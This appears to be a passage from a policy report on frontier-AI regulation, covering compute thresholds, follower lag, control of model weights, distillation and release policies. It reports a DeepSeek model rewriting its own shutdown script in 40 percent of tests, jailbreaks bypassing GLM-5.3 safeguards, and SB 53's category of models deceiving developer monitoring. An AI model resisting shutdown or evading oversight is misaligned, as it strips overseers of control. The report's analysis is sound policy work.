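### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. If the cutoff were about a third of the largest run's compute, the median forecast would be 6 to 8.

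These are yearly numbers, so comparing them with the cumulative total of 165 would exaggerate how many fewer models the relative threshold covers. In 2028 alone, the medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 and about 15 within a factor of ten of the largest run, a reduction of about two-thirds.

The drawback of a relative threshold is that it can jump. At the end of 2023 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a one-tenth rule would have applied from 5 × 10^24, half the EU figure. Grok-3 would have raised that to 4.6 × 10^25 in a single step. A new model the size of GPT-4o would have been well above the threshold one quarter and below it the next, with no change in its risks. Such jumps are easier to accept in a law meant only to monitor the frontier.

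Because the largest run so far can't shrink, the threshold would only rise, and a rival's release would not bring a developer under the rule. But a developer might not know whether it was covered. A developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 operations in autumn 2026 would have been covered if Grok 4 was the largest model, but not if GPT-6 Astra was. A regulator could publish the threshold every quarter, but Erben and colleagues found that developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months before training, so developers would still have to guess.

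Ranking models avoids the choice of a ratio but requires choosing a cutoff rank. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. An April 2025 version of its documentation, *Large-scale AI models*, used the top 5. Researchers can easily change such a definition, but the same change in a law would bring many more models under it.

### How many developers would be too many

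One way to set a limit for this premise is to use the number of developers that regulators can supervise. If it takes two full-time evaluators to follow one developer closely, the EU's team of 36 could follow 18. The premise would then fail if more than 18 developers each released, within one year, a model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

The evidence suggests this has not happened. In mid-2025 there were five such developers, even without the one-year limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still attributed the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and research labs. How long this lasts depends partly on how quickly others catch up.

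The answer is less certain for the developers the EU has to supervise, those with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. There were at least 12 in mid-2025, but some of the 22 borderline models may belong to other developers, and chips have become cheaper since. The total could have passed 18 by now without anyone outside the Commission knowing. The number of models is a bigger strain on supervision. If GovAI's median estimate of 77 models by the end of 2026 is right, there would be about two for every evaluator.

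That ratio overstates the work in some respects. Kumar and Manning note that their count includes models offered only outside the EU, for example in China, and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. Old models also need less attention than new ones. On the other hand, the count leaves out companies that modify someone else's model heavily enough to take on a provider's duties.

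This premise, unlike the one about compute, depends partly on the government's own choices. With the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends, and still two per developer, the limit would be 80 developers instead of 18. Hiring is therefore a shaping action in Leveson's sense, though not a quick one. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff but had not yet found a head for its safety unit.

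## Measuring how fast followers catch up

Even if only a few developers are at the frontier, rules aimed at them lose some of their effect once others can do the same things. Follower lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. A safeguard that applies only to the leaders can gain roughly that much time.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 28 August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is also good at building such attacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards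 64 to 100 percent of the time. If the two models are comparable, the restricted release gave defenders a head start of four to five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have measured similar lags.

### Two dates and a score

Suppose that a follower releases a model on date D and it scores s on some test. Its lag is:

lag = D − T(s)

where T(s) is the first date on which any frontier model scored s or more.

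*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this definition using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and counts only frontier models that the public could use. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

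By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the meantime. An average taken only on release days will therefore be shorter than an average over every day.

Neither figure covers the newest frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. As of 3 December, no open-weight model had matched that score. If one first does so in May 2027, the lag for that level will be about six months. The measured lag describes gaps that followers have already closed, but a regulator usually wants to know how long the present gap will last, which nobody can measure yet. A regulator could at least publish the highest unmatched score beside the lag, with the date a frontier model reached it.

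The release date also needs a definition. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A rule concerned with copies that nobody can recall should use the later date, when the weights were released.

### What a gap in points means

Epoch AI measures lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which works like the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. A high score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

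ECI points have no natural zero. They don't convert into a fixed percentage of tasks solved, because scores rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. A gap is easiest to understand when compared with the gap between two known models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at 8 points. That is about the gap between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

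Such comparisons are valid only within one edition of the index, because the scores change as new data come in. OpenAI's o3 scored about 6 points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 figures, but under 3 points below it in the May 2026 edition. A rule that sets a limit in points would have to name the edition.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a simpler model in which points do have a fixed meaning. The probability that model i solves task j is:

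p = σ(θi − δj)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve. The odds of success are then e^(θi − δj), so a given difference in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the results so that 200 points roughly triple the odds and 400 points multiply them by ten.

In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the better model is better at every task by the same factor, which is often untrue of real models.

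All such scales are hard to apply over long periods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every past model on a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and a new benchmark can't separate old models that all fail it.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's best-known estimate, published in October 2025, is that open-weight models lag the frontier by three months. The calculated average for the period since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The next estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, was four months. That increase is well within the first estimate's uncertainty, and the method had also changed. In October, Epoch AI measured the time between frontier and open-weight models reaching each level of capability.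 In May, it calculated for each day how long ago the frontier was last at a level that the day's best open-weight model could match, which includes the waiting time between releases.

Both estimates use a lenient test for whether a follower has caught up. For the May figure, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

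The stricter rule is closer to the definition above, but a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so its lag is counted from GPT-5's release eight months earlier. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, its lag would have been counted from the next model to pass that level, which was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 at the latest, and could have been more than three months shorter. Some allowance for error is sensible, but its size has to be published with the figure.

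CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer, at about eight months. In CAISI's tests the model matched GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching models released only two months before. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber capability.

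The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured the lag in cyber capability that month. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Each end of the range comes from a different kind of test, so it is not a confidence interval. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

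The most recent cyber estimate is from October 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of the ECI for cyber skills and estimates that GLM-5.3 is at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Data and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with the frontier, all skills | 3.5 months | 90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months; gap of 7 points (0 to 14) |
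| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under stricter matching | Gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, all skills | About 8 months | 16 benchmarks, 35 models |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall figure |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months | 70 short tasks; 10 runs per model on the main simulated network |
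| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's cyber index |

Much of the disagreement about how far followers lag in general capability comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when a follower has matched the leader. Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag for the first half of 2026. The estimate is shorter after allowing for statistical error, and longer on tests that developers have not seen.

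The cyber estimates do not establish a trend. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but said this result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Barry's longer figure may partly reflect those jumps. It was also published seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, which adds to the lag if one counts to the publication date.

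### Chinese developers and the second tier

"Open-weight", "Chinese" and "follower" describe different groups, and a rule may depend on only one of them. People often treat them as the same because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. The Chinese leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months ahead of Ergo.

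Some followers keep their models closed. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scores 155.1 points on Epoch AI's index, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had passed two months earlier. Alibaba previewed its closed Qwen 3.6 Max later that month. It scores 150.2 points, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. On the same day as Alibaba's preview, Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, that scored slightly higher than Qwen. Tracking only the lag of the best open-weight model would therefore have missed Meta, which was closer to the frontier than any open-weight developer.

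The same data include estimates of training compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's legal threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24, and scored 148.2 less than six months after GPT-5 became the first model to pass that level. A safeguard that applies only above 10^25 operations can therefore protect at most until a model like these catches up.

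How far followers trail the leaders can depend heavily on the skill tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Until then, according to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

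A week later, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* pointed the other way. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes did not give the lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark.

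Both institutes belong to governments that have an interest in how China's progress looks, but they publish their scores and methods, which makes their results easier to check than a developer's own claims. They also both found a four-month lag in GLM-5.2's short-task cyber skills.

### What distorts the measurement

Developers can train on material that resembles well-known public tests, which raises a model's scores more than it improves the model's general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this pattern. In CAISI's evaluation, it was within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and ahead of it on three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 percent, while Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

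A forum analysis found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It timed how long open models took to pass scores that closed models had already passed, in about 110 cases. The lag was roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six on the nine public ones. Training towards the tests may not explain all of this difference. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Several public tests are also so easy for current models that they can't reveal a gap. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers, and still found a long lag.

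Followers catch up faster in some skills than in others, so an average lag is misleading for a particular danger. In Z.ai's own results, as reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8) but far lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 percent to 78.0). So even "cyber capability" covers two skills with different lags. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial understanding that uses 60 photographs to test reasoning about furniture assembly.

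Distillation can also make the lag unstable. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs may catch up quickly, but only while it can obtain them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the weak cyber results support him. The results are consistent with distillation, since a student model learns little about a skill that its teacher refuses to demonstrate, but they are equally consistent with Moonshot having put less effort into cyber training. If distillation explains part of the short lags, leaders could lengthen them by detecting and blocking it, which would be a shaping action in Leveson's terms.

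Measured lags also start from public releases, so they are too short whenever a leading company already has a stronger model in-house. Other biases make them too long. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities. CAISI tested several American models with some safeguards turned off, which suits a comparison of capability. But a criminal would face those safeguards and could remove the ones on an open-weight model, so the practical gap for misuse may be smaller than the measured one.

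### Which lag for which duty

No single lag suits every rule, so a register of premises should name the lag each duty depends on. The pairings below apply the method, though none of the four laws requires anyone to measure lag.

| Duty or rule | Lag to track | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to a dangerous skill, or protecting weights from theft | Best open-weight model in that skill, on private tests, from the day its weights are public | 4 to 7 months in cyber |
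| Duties that start at a compute threshold | Best model below the threshold, open or closed | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Supervising a few developers individually | Each developer's best model, open or closed, on a general index | 2 months for Meta in April 2026 |
| Yearly review of definitions and safety frameworks | Shortest recent lag in any skill that could cause severe harm | 4 months in cyber |

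Protecting weights belongs in the first row because a thief gains little from stolen weights once an open-weight model can do the same things. Stealing the weights of models the leaders had built since then would still matter. Based on the last row, a yearly review seems too slow for cyber risks. A capability that was new when a company reviewed its framework in January could be available to anyone by summer.

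Rules that rely on cloud companies to notice dangerous use would need another measure, the time until a model of the same capability runs on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this time at a year or less.

To use a lag as an indicator, a regulator has to decide how much time the safeguard needs to provide. If defenders need six months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, the premise could be that no open-weight model matches the frontier's cyber skills in less than six months. Two shorter lags in a row would contradict it. The premise has already failed on AISI's short tasks, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 was four. It narrowly held on AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was further back.

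A regulator should name the test in advance, because if it waited to see both results, it could choose the convenient one. The short tasks are better for early warning, since there are more of them and they would probably show a narrowing gap first. The simulated networks are closer to a real attack, though they have no active defenders, and would be more useful for deciding how strongly to respond.

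## The premise that model weights stay closed

Many legal duties assume that a developer can control the model it built, which is true only while the developer decides who has the weights.

| Duty | While the weights are closed | Once anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The developer can see requests and look for misuse | The developer learns what users and researchers choose to reveal |
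| Correcting faults | One update changes the model for every user | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep the fault |
| Restricting access | The developer can refuse a user, a country or a type of request | Licence terms still apply, but users can remove the safeguards |
| Withdrawing or recalling | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can stop distributing the model, but can't retrieve copies |

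A closed model can become unavailable within a day. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a Chinese technology column, reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide for 18 days. Such an order could not have removed an open-weight model from its users' computers.

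The same column shows that the developer of an open-weight model may know little about how others use it. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor announced a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An outside developer discovered this within a day from a model name in technical logs.

Downloaded weights don't include the safeguards that run on a developer's servers. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model attempted this 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who runs a downloaded copy without adding filters can expect a rate closer to 40 percent.

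### What the EU and California can still do

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Some enforcement is still possible after the weights are public. The Commission can test the model without anyone's permission, fine the provider, and have it take down its own files and publish a safer version. But the provider can't recall copies on other people's machines. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the provider can't do any of these to copies it doesn't control.

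California's SB 53 has no recall power to lose, since it relies on transparency and reporting. It counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
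- Deception by a frontier model that gets around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Once the weights are public, nobody needs authorisation to obtain them, and a model running on a stranger's computer has no developer monitoring to evade. The model could still cause catastrophic harm or escape control there without the developer ever finding out. The state would then depend on someone else reporting the incident to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, where the California Department of Technology says to submit reports.

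Even for closed models, the first definition makes the theft of a developer's weights a reportable incident only once someone dies or is injured. California might therefore not learn that the premise had failed until someone had been hurt.

### Deliberate release

Weights most often become public because the developer publishes them. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot published those of the full Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The practice spread partly from the United States. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Meta's open-weight Llama.

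These releases are widely downloaded. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in a year on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Both outlets are Chinese state media, but they attribute the figures to Hugging Face. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one automated system can fetch the same model thousands of times.

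Most models with published weights are too weak to matter to a law about catastrophic risk. The premise fails when a developer publishes the weights of a model that is strong in a dangerous skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The model's developer, Z.ai, can't cut off an attacker who runs it privately.

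### Theft and leaks

In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither leak involved the leading model at the time. Both became known because the files appeared in public. A government or competitor that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

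In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published the standard study of the problem for the research institute RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, gives the main results. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. They also defined five security levels. A laboratory at Level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at Level 3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders. Level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

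These levels have become the usual vocabulary, and later work has concentrated on reaching the highest, Level 5. Nevo proposes a national programme to do so in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first version of the detailed requirements. Specialists were still drafting these requirements two years after the RAND study, which suggests that Level 5 was some way off.

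Each laboratory's security level is harder to determine. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that nobody publicly states these levels and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not to reach a particular security level. To check this part of the premise, a regulator would need confidential access or an independent assessor.

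A developer that protects its weights can still lose other secrets. RAND has extended its security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. It considers these far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A rival that steals them still has to train its own model, but the theft shortens follower lag.

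One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) requires protection of unreleased weights only for models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight ..." on the market, presumably because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free. Read literally, though, the condition covers any model that matches even the weakest open one, which is nearly all of them. A regulator copying this idea would have to specify that the comparison is with the best open-weight model, and in which skill.

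### Copying through a model's outputs

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. The developer can still monitor its model and switch it off, but a competitor's model now has some of the same abilities and may lack the same safeguards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. It accuses the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and calls distillation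 the core of their development strategy.

Some of the agencies' details don't fit together. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later revisions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the period they give is wrong. They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became available only in June 2026, less than two months before K3's weights came out, so its data probably affected only the last stages of training.

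These errors don't refute the main accusation, which is consistent with Anthropic's. But a count of exchanges shows how much effort went into distillation, not how much ability it produced. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither set of disclosures shows how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

Some evidence suggests that developers can restore this part of the premise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates from early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the equivalent figure for reasoning tokens, a 10- to 100-fold reduction. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so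 the true reduction may be smaller. The defences also cannot remove abilities that published models have already gained through distillation.

### The NTIA's monitoring programme

The closest official precedent for monitoring a premise about AI is American. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, to review the risks and benefits of open weights. Its July 2024 report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and set up a continuing programme with three steps:

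1. Collect evidence on what open models can do, the harm they cause and how far they trail closed models.
2. Evaluate the evidence by comparing indicators with thresholds chosen for each risk.
3. Act when the added risks of open weights substantially outweigh the added benefits, by restricting access to some models or by other means.

For each risk, the government would keep a record of leading indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. This is close to Leveson's method, except that it starts from risks instead of assumptions. The NTIA also wanted officials to track how far open models lag behind closed ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". It recommended auditing the best closed models as well, since their abilities indicate what open models will soon be able to do.

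The NTIA illustrated the programme with the risk that AI helps an individual build a weapon. The two indicators are how much education the person would need and how easily they could get the materials. Each has four levels, giving 16 combinations with suggested responses. The government could restrict access to certain models in 11 of these and would do nothing in three. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon using legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

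The grid is only an example, and even a completed one would not have been binding, because the responsible agency "may or may not decide to recommend" an option. The NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the programme in his first weeks in office and asked for a new AI action plan within 180 days, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models. The revocation did not cancel the NTIA's non-binding recommendations, but it removed the policy they belonged to.

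Part of the first step continues outside the NTIA. The NTIA had counted on the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, to test leading models. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models show how long the runway is. But they amount to a programme in the NTIA's sense only if officials also decide how short a runway would call for action.

### The argument over open weights

The NTIA based its advice on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other technology. In 2024 it found too little evidence on this risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

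Open weights also have large benefits. Academics can examine and modify a model in ways a closed service does not allow, including for research on safety, bias and interpretability. Small businesses get access to technology they could not afford to develop. The NTIA added that restrictions might drive talent and investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if developers in other countries kept publishing weights. It thought other safeguards, such as better email filters or controls on dangerous materials, would often reduce harm more effectively than restricting weights.

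Some businesses want open weights because nobody can take back a model they have downloaded, even if its supplier raises prices or a government issues an order. Regulators worry about open weights for the same reason. The column on Anthropic's 18-day shutdown reports that the legal AI company Harvey and the information company Thomson Reuters, like Cursor, recently moved from closed American models to open Chinese ones. 王 attributes the change to fear that someone else could cut off access to a closed model.

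The main reply is that release cannot be undone. The NTIA itself warned that once an ability appears in an open-weight model, removing it from circulation may be impossible, so restrictions work best before the first release.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a test when it is applied repeatedly, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten successive models could each pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, yet the tenth might be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model from two years earlier.

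The NTIA's factual finding is now more than two years old, and the evidence has changed. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, an open model gave substantial help with a real attack. The marginal risk depends on whether attackers could have got the same help from a closed model, whose developer might have noticed them and closed their accounts. Openness could still be the better choice, since defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but the 2024 report can't settle the question.

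### Where developers and governments stand

The leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their strongest models closed. Meta, whose Llama models did much to establish open release, kept Muse Spark closed, while Amazon has released Ergo openly.

The US government has not settled its position. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Kimi K3 squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. The September advisory on distillation called for American companies to defend themselves better. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

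*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has yet to choose a balance between encouraging open source and maintaining "security and controllability". President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech, though some observers read it as a decision in favour of open weights. Policy analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had warned that month that a change in regulation might be imminent.

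Chinese companies have begun to hold back some of their best work without waiting for a rule. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and offers them only to a limited set of domestic research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. DeepSeek went furthest in writing down its conditions, in a policy published on 3 December 2026. It still favours open weights, but it now approves a model's online service and the release of its weights separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe three tiers:

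| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the frontier or above it | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

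DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests candidate models without its online service's safeguards, since people who download the weights won't have those safeguards. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and teams, with outside experts invited when necessary.

The tiers turn the marginal-risk argument into a rule and share its weakness. If a competitor published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 overnight without any change to the model. DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself, and as 刘 remarks, it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

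If these policies last, the premise could hold again for future models even though it has failed for present ones. A register should therefore record whether the premise holds for each new generation of models, and separately list the dangerous abilities that are already public.

### Indicators for control of weights

The three ways of losing control leave different evidence, so each needs its own indicator. A fourth indicator can give warning before a release. The limits are illustrative.

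| What to watch | How to measure it | Reading that would contradict the premise or give warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Every quarter, rank models in each dangerous skill and note which have public weights | An open-weight model is among the top ten, for a rule that relies on recall |
| Theft or leak | Have independent assessors rate every developer whose best model is ahead of all open ones, and count confirmed thefts | One confirmed theft; a rating below the level the rule needs is a warning |
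| Copying through outputs | Collect figures on detected extraction from several developers, and test followers' models privately | A follower matches a restricted skill after large-scale extraction aimed at that skill |
| Release policies | Record developers' published conditions for releasing weights, and any models they hold back | None on its own; a major developer dropping its conditions is a warning |

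A rise in extraction figures may only mean that developers have become better at detecting extraction. Testing followers' models shows whether the abilities have spread, though it can't prove where they came from.

The planned responses also have to differ. Before a release, a regulator with the necessary powers can ask for further tests or a delay. Afterwards, it can only prepare others for the consequences, for example by warning makers of vulnerable software and helping them issue fixes faster. For theft, the first step in California would be to require developers to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

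## Datasets and expert panels that can supply the evidence

Governments don't yet collect most of the figures needed for the indicators on compute, developer counts, follower lag and control of weights. Researchers, evaluators and two government institutes supply much of the existing data. They collect it for their own purposes, so a regulator has to check whether a source is good enough to test a particular premise.

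### Six things to ask of a source

| Property | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does it include every model or company the premise is about? | A list of five leading developers can't show how many others have passed a threshold |
| Timeliness | How old are the figures when they come out, and when will the next ones follow? | In November 2026, Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 operations was nearly a year and a half old |
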